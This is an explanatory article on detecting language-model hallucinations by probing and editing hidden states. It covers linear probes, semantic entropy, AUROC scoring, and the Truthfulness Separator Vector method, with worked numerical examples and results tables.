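# Editing a Language Model's Internal States to Detect Its Hallucinations

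## Hallucinations, hidden states and probes

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is false or has no support in the material or instructions the user supplied. To produce each piece, the network also computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which carry an imperfect signal of whether the output is sound. Many detectors read that signal directly. A newer group of methods first changes the numbers with an added vector, a small trained adapter or a deliberate disturbance to make the signal easier to read.

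### Three kinds of hallucination

The familiar kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The paper traces such errors to both pretraining and later training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training doesn't fix this, because most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score.

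A statement can also contradict or go beyond a text it should be based on. Suppose a model has to summarise an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the model could hallucinate by saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine, or by adding that China had started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions. Even a true statement can be a hallucination of this kind. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used a question about the number of chromosomes in a human diploid cell, together with a passage that wrongly gives the number as 2. A model that answers 46 is correct, but under their definition the answer is a hallucination because it departs from the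 passage.

Models that act on a user's behalf can hallucinate without asserting anything. They act through tool calls, which are short structured commands that other software executes, such as a flight booking with fields for origin, destination and date. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) gives the example of a user who says only "I want to fly to Sydney". If the model fills in 26 March 2027 as the date, it has made the date up, and the software would book the flight. Under the standard of specification grounding, a value is hallucinated if the user neither stated nor implied it, even if it happens to match the date the user had in mind. If the user says "tomorrow" and the model writes that word in a field that needs a numeric date, the format is wrong but the value is not hallucinated.

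Papers use different definitions for types of hallucination. In the taxonomy, "intrinsic" covers only output that contradicts the input, so the invented COVID-19 sentence is "extrinsic". Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use "intrinsic" for anything the supplied context doesn't support, which makes the same sentence "intrinsic". *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses clearer terms. It distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world, and an output can have either one without the other.

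### Tokens, layers and the linear probe

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector's path as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens' streams, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

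A hidden state is the value of that sum for one token after one layer. A model with 32 layers that processes 20 tokens computes 640 hidden states, and in a large model each one can hold tens of thousands of numbers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Whatever a layer adds to the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a hidden state can hold a lot of information that the next word doesn't reveal.

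In a toy model with two numbers per vector, a token might start at (1.0, 0.2). If the first layer adds (0.3, 0.5) and the second adds (0.2, −0.2), the hidden state is then (1.5, 0.5).

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state, in this case "hallucinated" or "sound". The usual choice is a linear probe, which Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, apply to every token as the model writes:

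p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability of hallucination. Training adjusts w and b until p is high on hidden states from known hallucinations and low on the rest.

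Suppose training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For the hidden state (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and sigmoid(2.0) is about 0.88, so the probe flags the token. A second token with hidden state (0.2, 1.0) gives 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −1.1 and a score of about 0.25. The points that score exactly 0.5 lie on the straight line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5. A real probe works the same way on thousands of numbers, and the line becomes a flat boundary in a space with that many dimensions. Linear separability is how well one such boundary can divide the two classes. If hallucinated and sound states are mixed together, no choice of w and b will separate them, so training the probe better won't help.

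### A confident model can be wrong

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and a low probability is often a warning of hallucination. But there are many exceptions, which is why researchers read hidden states even though doing so requires access to the model's internals.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly on each of several attempts. They then asked the same questions in a slightly different prompt, such as one written as a child seeking help with a school project. Mistral-Instruct had correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but under the new prompt it named J.K. Rowling with a probability of 0.99. Llama-Instruct changed its answer for the gas that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off from hydrogen chloride to hydrogen, with a probability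 of 0.98. Even with the probability threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 10% to 40% of the hallucinations scored above it. A later paper, *HACK* (2025), reports a share of 9% to 43%. Both ranges cover only questions that the model had shown it could answer, so neither gives the rate of confident errors in ordinary use. They do show that a simple probability threshold would miss some hallucinations.

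Tool calls have the same problem. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that models filled in fabricated values with more than 80% confidence and gave some grounded values low confidence. The confidence distributions for fabricated and grounded values overlapped heavily.

Two other scores are meant to improve on the raw probability. Token entropy uses the probabilities p of all candidates for the next token, not just the chosen one, and is computed as −Σ p log p. If two candidates have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms); at 0.99 and 0.01 it drops to 0.06. Its weakness is that it doesn't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", token entropy is high even though both answers mean the same thing.

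Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and put two answers in the same group when each implies the other. They then compute the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the answers. Ten phrasings of "Paris" form one group, so the entropy is 0. Five answers of "Naples", three of "Rome" and two of "Berlin" give shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an entropy of about 1.03.

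Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the extra computation for this sampling at five to ten times that of a single answer. The answers must also be compared for meaning, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers make 45 pairs. The method in that paper needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, but it still has to generate several answers for each one the user sees.

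Semantic entropy has a more basic limit: it measures inconsistency, so a model that repeats one wrong answer ten times gets a score of 0. The Rowling answer above scored almost 0. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### Scoring a detector

The standard measure for comparing detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on where each detector sets its threshold. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated output. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

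Suppose three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. They form nine pairs of one hallucination and one sound answer. The hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three sound answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The hallucination has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Using a detector requires choosing a threshold, which determines its recall and false positive rate. Recall is the share of hallucinations it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound outputs it flags by mistake. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example flags the answers scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, for a recall of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/3. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm without changing the recall. Lowering it to 0.35 catches every hallucination but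 brings the false alarm back.

Obeso and colleagues label their training data by having a strong language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in a text. To test this pipeline, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left alone. So the labels a probe learns from can be wrong fairly often.

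A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless at a strict threshold. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's tests on tool calls, a linear probe on the unedited Qwen3-4B model had an AUROC of 0.782 but caught only 3.8% of the hallucinations when false alarms were limited to 1% of sound outputs. Designing the test includes deciding which measure to trust and how much the frequency of hallucinations matters.

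Judged by AUROC, the entropy scores look useful on some tests and no better than chance on others. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of tasks and models, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's main test, on invented tool-call values, semantic entropy scored 0.639 and token entropy 0.674. Both fell slightly below 0.5 on an out-of-distribution test, with tool calls of a different kind from the training data. In the broadest comparison, Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets with three small open models. The ranking of the scores on one dataset barely predicted the ranking on another (a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order). For Llama-2-13B on answers that had to stick to a source text, the best signal was the length of the answer, with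 an AUROC of 0.75. These models are old and newer ones may behave differently, but the results suggest that uncertainty is not a reliable general-purpose way to detect hallucinations.

### Reading, correcting and detecting

Anyone who can run a model's weights can get at its hidden states, and there are three things to do with them.

One way to use hidden states is to read them without changing the network, as a plain probe does. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, which removes nearly all of the computation needed for sampling. How well hallucinations can be detected from an unedited model's hidden states varies with the data.

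Researchers can also edit hidden states to change what the model writes. An activation edit is any change to hidden states while the network runs. The most common kind adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, at a chosen layer. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues computed a steering vector as the difference between the average internal state for grounded answers and the average for hallucinated ones. Adding a multiple of it during generation should push the model towards the grounded answer. They measured whether the model gave the right answer and whether it could still predict ordinary Wikipedia text, and found that edits to the residual stream made it worse at predicting that text. Because a steering vector adds no new knowledge, they tested only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least four of five samples.

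The remaining use is to edit the hidden states only to make them easier for a detector to read. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction explicitly in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. They add their vector after the model has finished its answer, so the user's text doesn't change, and a classifier reads the edited hidden state of the last token. Their reason for editing is that training for next-token prediction rewards fluent text and doesn't specifically train the network to separate true answers from false ones. In a two-dimensional plot of LLaMA-3.1-8B's final hidden states, true and false answers overlap heavily before the edit and form separate clusters after it. The plot is weaker evidence than a gain in AUROC would be, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can create overlap that isn't there in the full space.

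Adding the same vector v to every hidden state can help a linear probe separate them only if the vector is added at a layer below the one the probe reads. The layers above the edit are nonlinear, so the same vector can change two hidden states differently by the time the probe reads them. If v is added at the probe's own layer, every hidden state moves by v and only the constant term changes: w·(h + v) + b = w·h + (w·v + b).

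Editing a model's internal states to detect hallucinations is easier than editing them to correct hallucinations. The network doesn't have to contain the right answer, as long as hallucinated and sound outputs respond differently to the edit. Damage to fluency also doesn't matter if nobody sees the edited network's text. Sometimes, though, the edited network writes the answer that people see. Obeso and colleagues train some of their probes together with a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, in the layers below the probe. The adapter is active while the model writes, so it can change the answer as well as the probe's reading. They therefore add a penalty during training to keep the text close to the original model's.

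## What an unedited model's hidden states reveal

How much an edit can improve detection depends on how well a probe detects hallucinations without one. Many probes reach an AUROC of 0.85 or more on data similar to their training data. On less similar data, some do almost as well, while others do barely better than guessing.

### How probes came into use

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small nonlinear classifier on labelled statements that the model had read but not written. The classifier took the hidden state of the last token and predicted whether the statement was true.

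Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already managed without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They subtract the average hidden state of all the "yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for "no", which removes most of the effect of the word itself. A linear probe then gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

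(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 for both statements meet this condition, so the second term is there to favour a clear choice. It is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0025 for 0.95 and 0.05. Across five models and ten datasets, the probe got 71.2% of the answers right, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

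But the formula isn't specific to truth, since any feature that takes opposite values in the two statements can satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the related objection that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be the knowledge researchers are looking for.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes detect errors much better when they read the hidden state at the answer itself. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford". For Mistral-7b-instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths problems. The paper also found cases where the correct answer could be identified from the hidden states but the model kept writing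 a wrong one.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in the hidden states that correspond to whether the model knows about a given person or thing. When these directions indicate that it doesn't, any answer it gives about that subject may be hallucinated.

Kossen and colleagues train semantic entropy probes without correct answers as labels, because the training target comes from the model's own samples. To check what the probe had learned, they gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to its trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though its training data contained no such passages.

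### A second model as the reader

When any model reads a source and a summary that contradicts it, its hidden states might reflect the contradiction, even if another model wrote the summary. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Single Direction of Truth* with an "observer", a separate language model that reads a source text followed by a possible continuation. A linear probe on the observer's residual stream at the final full stop predicts whether the source supports the last sentence. This works even if the continuation comes from a commercial model whose hidden states are inaccessible.

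Two of the datasets consist of news articles and summaries, for which GPT-4.1 models wrote either a faithful sentence or one with an invented detail. The third, ContraTales, has 2,000 short stories whose last sentence either fits the story or contradicts it, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. The paper reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hallucinated.

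On the news datasets the probe scored 0.99 and 0.97, which was 5 to 8 points better than the strongest alternative, a classifier based on how attention divides between the source and the new text. On ContraTales the probe scored 0.75 and that classifier only 0.48. Across all the datasets, the paper reports that the probe beat its baselines by 5 to 27 points. The 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because if half the endings are contradictory, a detector that flags every story has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The largest observer, Gemma-2-27B, scored 0.84.

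In Gemma-2 models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the probes' scores rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones. With the 9-billion-parameter model on one of the news datasets, F1 reached 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. A probe trained on one news dataset lost little accuracy on the other, whereas the F1 of a simple word-overlap test fell from 0.78 to 0.42. But the high news scores may partly reflect how the researchers made the data. A language model told to invent a detail may write in a recognisable style that naturally occurring hallucinations may not share.

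The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They took the weight vector of a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, scaled it by factors from −60 to +60, and added it once at the start of generation while the model summarised news articles. GPT-4.1 judged 128 summaries for each factor. At +60, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and under 5% were repetitive. At −60, 35% contained hallucinations, but 84% were repetitive.

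The paper treats this as evidence that the direction causally controls hallucination, but the repetition suggests that the direction may partly separate repeated material from new material. Repeated phrases, quoted posts and formulaic language consistently scored lowest when the researchers ran a probe over a million passages of unrelated text. A summary that repeats itself makes few new claims, so it has fewer chances to get something wrong.

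In another experiment, more relevant to editing for detection, they trained the observers for two passes over 1,000 correct ContraTales endings and then trained new probes on the changed networks. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89 for Gemma-2-9B, by 0.17 for Gemma-2-2B, and by 0.10 for GPT-2-small. Changing the network therefore made correct and hallucinated endings easier for a linear probe to separate, even though the network's extra training included no hallucinated ones. The gain might be smaller on stories from another source, because the correct endings all came from one model and the extra training may simply have made them more familiar to the observer.

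### Signals across layers, attention heads and experts

A model's hidden states can indicate that it is likely to answer incorrectly before it has written anything. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the question's hidden states at one middle layer. Running the network takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate a single token. For Qwen2.5-7B on the TriviaQA dataset, its AUROC was 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 with the answer included, compared with 0.785 for semantic entropy. It had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of models and datasets. The comparison used the best-performing layer for each method in each combination, which can make scores higher than they would be with a layer fixed in advance.

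An earlier layer worked better than the last one. On another question set, WebQuestions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined. LLaMA-2-7B peaked around layer 14 of 32. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the final layers discard information about confidence because predicting the next token doesn't require it. Kossen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for long answers, where the next token often depends more on grammar than on whether the answer is right. Both explanations fit the curves, but neither paper tests them directly.

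Since the best layer varies, a detector could use all of them. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, compress a token's hidden state at each layer to 128 numbers. They feed this sequence to a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each layer. With five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC on three datasets was only 0.1 to 2.5 points higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer.

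The signal can also be spread over many attention heads, the units within a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among T tokens, according to how much it draws from each. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) measures how concentrated those weights are by computing log T − H, where H is their entropy. With four tokens, equal weights give 0, and putting all the weight on one token gives log 4, or about 1.39. A linear probe receives this value for each head, averaged over the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA with three small models, and between 0.77 and 0.95 on school maths problems.

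The signal was spread across many heads, which held much of the same information. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights in the probe even raised the AUROC on TriviaQA slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. The useful heads also varied by dataset, and the probe did not select any one head on all four, which makes the signal hard to summarise in a rule that would work across datasets.

Mixture-of-experts models have additional internal signals that can be used to detect hallucinations. Each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Gemma-4-26B, for example, uses 8 of 128, plus one that is always active. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) measured how uncertain the routing was, how much the chosen experts' outputs differed, and how evenly the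 model used its experts over the answer. They trained a classifier on six such signals and two standard ones to score every token for hallucination.

The new detector uses an answer's highest token score as the score for the whole answer, and its AUROC averaged 0.91 on Gemma and 0.88 on a smaller model, OLMoE. HaluNet, an existing detector that reads hidden states and output probabilities, scored 0.90 and 0.85, so the improvement for whole answers was small. The new detector can also flag individual tokens, though less accurately, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

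None of the routing signals was reliable on both models. One measure of how evenly the model used its experts had an AUROC of 0.82 on Gemma and 0.60 on OLMoE. The router's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.33 on Gemma, so it was usually higher for sound answers than for hallucinations. Collecting all the signals and running the classifier made generation take about three times as long.

### Information the output layer may not use

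A signal that a probe can read easily may still have little effect on the text. Suppose the last hidden state has two numbers, and the matrix that turns it into token scores has only zeros in its second column. The second number then has no effect on the scores, however well it separates hallucinated from non-hallucinated output.

*TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The researchers had three models describe 5,000 photographs, then compared the mentioned objects that were in the photographs with those the models had made up. A linear classifier on the last layer's hidden states separated the two groups clearly, while the probability a model gave to the object's name separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.64.

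To explain the gap, they took the difference v between the average hidden state for real objects and the average for invented ones. They then computed

‖Wv‖ / (‖W‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The three models had ratios of 0.0237, 0.0203 and 0.0154. The paper concludes from these small values that the output layer barely uses the direction v.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratios alone. A random direction in d dimensions typically has a ratio of 1/√d, which is 0.0156 for the 4,096-dimensional hidden states common in models of this size. By this measure, the output layer responds at least about as strongly to v as to a random direction. The gap in detection performance is better evidence, although it compares a classifier trained on labels with a raw probability that wasn't. A real object can also get a low probability simply because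 the model could have named something else in the picture first.

Training can make a model's output probabilities help distinguish real objects from invented ones. Wu and colleagues chose a special token that the models almost never write, such as an image placeholder, and trained a LoRA adapter to make it more probable at real objects than at invented ones. A penalty kept the captions close to the original model's. Without it, the model sometimes wrote the same caption whatever the image showed. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the special token's probability had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.637 for the ordinary probability of the object's name.

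### Why probes fail on new data

A probe can score well by learning something other than whether an answer is sound. Kossen and colleagues found a case of this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many are yes-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could therefore predict entropy well on this dataset just by recognising yes-no questions. Similarly, a probe trained on right and wrong answers might learn which topics the model is weak on, and would then fail on questions about other topics.

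Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a safer target than correctness because it is a property of the model itself. On a dataset left out of training, their probes trained on semantic entropy beat those trained on correctness by 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model. On familiar data, the two kinds did about equally well. The advantage of semantic entropy probes evidently doesn't hold everywhere. Suresh and colleagues tested other models and datasets, using 20 pairs of training and test data. Their own detector's AUROC was at most about 6% higher than that of ordinary last-layer probes, but 15% to 45% higher than that of semantic entropy probes.

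A detector that read every layer also transferred poorly to a different dataset. This cross-layer detector had an AUROC of 0.820 when it was trained and tested on TriviaQA with the original Llama-7B. When Suresh and colleagues tested the same detector on questions about cities and their countries, its AUROC was 0.574.

Orgad and colleagues concluded that probes transfer only between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. On tasks that called for different skills, their probes did no better than scores based on output probabilities. Bhatnagar and colleagues' results mostly fit this view. They fixed the layer in advance, trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector could read the answer. But questions about cities also call for factual recall, so similar skills don't guarantee transfer.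 Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's linear probe worked moderately well on familiar kinds of tool calls but collapsed on a new kind.

Some errors may leave no usable signal in the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. If that is right, a popular misconception that the model learned thoroughly will produce internal states much like those for a fact. Bhatnagar and colleagues likewise say their detector can't catch errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning. The observer study avoids part of this problem because its probe checks a text against a source that the observer has just read.

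For errors that are detectable in the hidden states, these results support Park and colleagues' reason for editing. Next-token training doesn't penalize a network if the difference between its hallucinated and non-hallucinated states is small or scattered, but a detector's designer can train for a larger difference, perhaps by adding just one vector. The labels for that training still come from particular datasets, so an edit can depend on them as much as a probe does.

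## Adding one trained vector

Park and colleagues call their steering vector the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). It has as many numbers as a hidden state, about 4,000 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. With 32 labelled answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their detector scored higher than a probe trained on about 500. The edit's contribution to that advantage is less clear, because the paper's main test of it compares the edit with a very weak alternative.

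### From the edit to a score

Once the answer is finished, the network processes the question and answer with one change, made to the hidden state of every token at a chosen layer:

h ← h + λv

Here v is the trained vector and λ is a fixed strength, set to 5. Every token of every answer gets the same addition, and the layers above run as usual. At the final layer, the detector takes the hidden state of the last token and divides it by its length to get a vector r of length 1. This loses little information because these lengths hardly vary between answers. They cluster around 140 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 300 and 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

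The detector compares r with two prototypes, μ_T and μ_H, which are vectors of length 1 that stand for the typical direction of truthful and hallucinated answers. Its score is the estimated probability that the answer is truthful:

p(truthful) = exp(κ μ_T·r) / [exp(κ μ_T·r) + exp(κ μ_H·r)]

The formula assumes that each class follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. The density is highest at the prototype and falls as the angle from it grows. κ, set to 10, controls how quickly it falls. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8), μ_T = (0.8, 0.6) and μ_H = (0, 1). The dot products of r with μ_T and μ_H are 0.96 and 0.8. Multiplying by 10 gives 9.6 and 8, so the score is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 0.83.

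With two classes, the formula simplifies to sigmoid(κ(μ_T − μ_H)·r). The last step is therefore an ordinary linear probe on r, with weights κ(μ_T − μ_H) and no constant term. If TSV beats other linear probes, the advantage must come from how the edit changes r or how training sets the prototypes.

### Why a constant shift can help

Adding the same vector for every answer can help a linear probe only through the nonlinear steps after the edit. The ReLU function, a common nonlinear step, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a truthful answer has the value −1 and a hallucinated one −2. A ReLU turns both into 0, so its output no longer distinguishes them. If the edit first adds 2 to each, the values become 1 and 0, which the ReLU doesn't change.

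A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the original difference would remain even without the edit. The two streams would hold −1 + 0 = −1 and −2 + 0 = −2, a gap of 1. With the edit, they hold 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 0 = 0, a gap of 2. In a real hidden state, thousands of other numbers vary for unrelated reasons, so a wider gap in one direction can make the classes easier to separate. The same principle applies to LLaMA models, although they use a smoother function than ReLU. Their attention and normalisation steps are also nonlinear.

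Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks with one hidden layer and random, frozen weights, where training can change only the constant added to each hidden unit. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, some choice of constants will almost certainly make the network approximate any given continuous function as closely as desired. In their proof, a very wide random layer almost certainly contains a small group of units that resembles the desired network, and sufficiently negative constants switch off all the other units by holding them at 0. In one experiment, they used a network with 32,000 hidden units for seven image-classification tasks, keeping the same random weights and changing only the constants. On most tasks, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size.

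The theorem shows that a constant shift isn't too simple to matter, but it doesn't guarantee that TSV will work. TSV has one number for each entry of the residual stream, whereas the theorem allows a separate constant for every hidden unit, and its proof uses enormously wide layers.

In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) trained a constant vector in nearly the same way to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. They then computed each text's final representation with and without the vector, and measured the change along the direction from the human prototype to the machine prototype. On 512 new pairs of texts, the average change was −1.671 for human-written text and +0.388 for machine-written text. If the vector had shifted every representation equally, the two averages would have been the same.

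### Learning from 32 labels

Training begins with a small labelled set, which has 32 answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. It minimises the usual classification loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(cᵢ | rᵢ)

where cᵢ is the correct class of answer i and N is the number of answers. The loss is small when every answer's r lies much closer to its own class's prototype than to the other one. Gradient descent changes only v, and the network's weights stay frozen. The prototypes follow a moving average:

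μ_c ← normalise(α μ_c + (1 − α) r̄_c)

In this formula, r̄_c is the average r for class c in the current batch, and "normalise" rescales the result to length 1. With α = 0.99, each update keeps 99% of the old prototype. Both v and the prototypes start from random values. The first stage makes 20 passes over the labelled answers.

A few dozen labelled answers can't cover every kind of error, so the second stage adds unlabelled answers, which any deployed model produces in large numbers. The detector gives each one a pseudo-label, which is its estimate of the class. If it always chose the more probable class, an early detector biased towards "truthful" might label almost everything truthful.

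Park and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each of the M unlabelled answers is a source that holds 1/M of the total. The two classes are destinations with fixed capacities, equal to their shares of the labelled set. Sending answer m to class c costs −log p(c | r_m), so improbable assignments are expensive. If Q_mc is the amount that goes from answer m to class c, the method minimises

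−Σ Q_mc log p(c | r_m) − εH(Q)

subject to the capacities. H(Q) is the entropy of the assignment. Its small weight, ε = 0.05, allows an answer to be split between the classes and makes the problem quick to solve. The Sinkhorn algorithm raises each probability to the power 1/ε, which is 20 here, and then alternately rescales the answers' totals and the classes' totals until both fit.

Suppose half of the labelled set is truthful, and four answers have truthful probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Picking the more probable class for each answer would label all four truthful. Optimal transport must match the labelled set's proportion, which allows only two truthful answers, so it gives the first two a truthful share of almost 1 and the last two a share of almost 0.

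The last two labels are doubtful, and the next step filters out such cases. It computes the cross-entropy between each pseudo-label and the detector's probabilities, which is high when they disagree. For the four answers, it is about 0.11, 0.23, 1.20 and 0.92. The method keeps the 128 answers with the lowest cross-entropy, adds them to the labelled set and trains for another 20 passes. If it kept only two of the four answers in the example, it would keep the first two and drop the last two, which were labelled "hallucinated" only because the other class was full.

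That may be why the assumed class shares matter little. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.832 when Park and colleagues assumed equal classes and 0.843 when they used the true shares. The selected pseudo-labels were 95.3% correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% correct on TriviaQA. When the researchers flipped labels until a quarter of them were wrong, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.813. Across the four datasets, the second stage added 3 to 5 points over using the labelled answers alone.

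### Results on two small models

The main comparison is with a passive probe, which reads hidden states without editing them. Park and colleagues used the small nonlinear classifier that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. They trained both this probe and a version of TSV on every label in the training data. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model and dataset | TSV, 32 or 64 labels | Passive probe, all labels | TSV, all labels |
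|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.782 | 0.855 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.886 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, NQ Open | 0.761 | 0.628 | 0.780 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.887 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.848 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NQ Open | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.762 |

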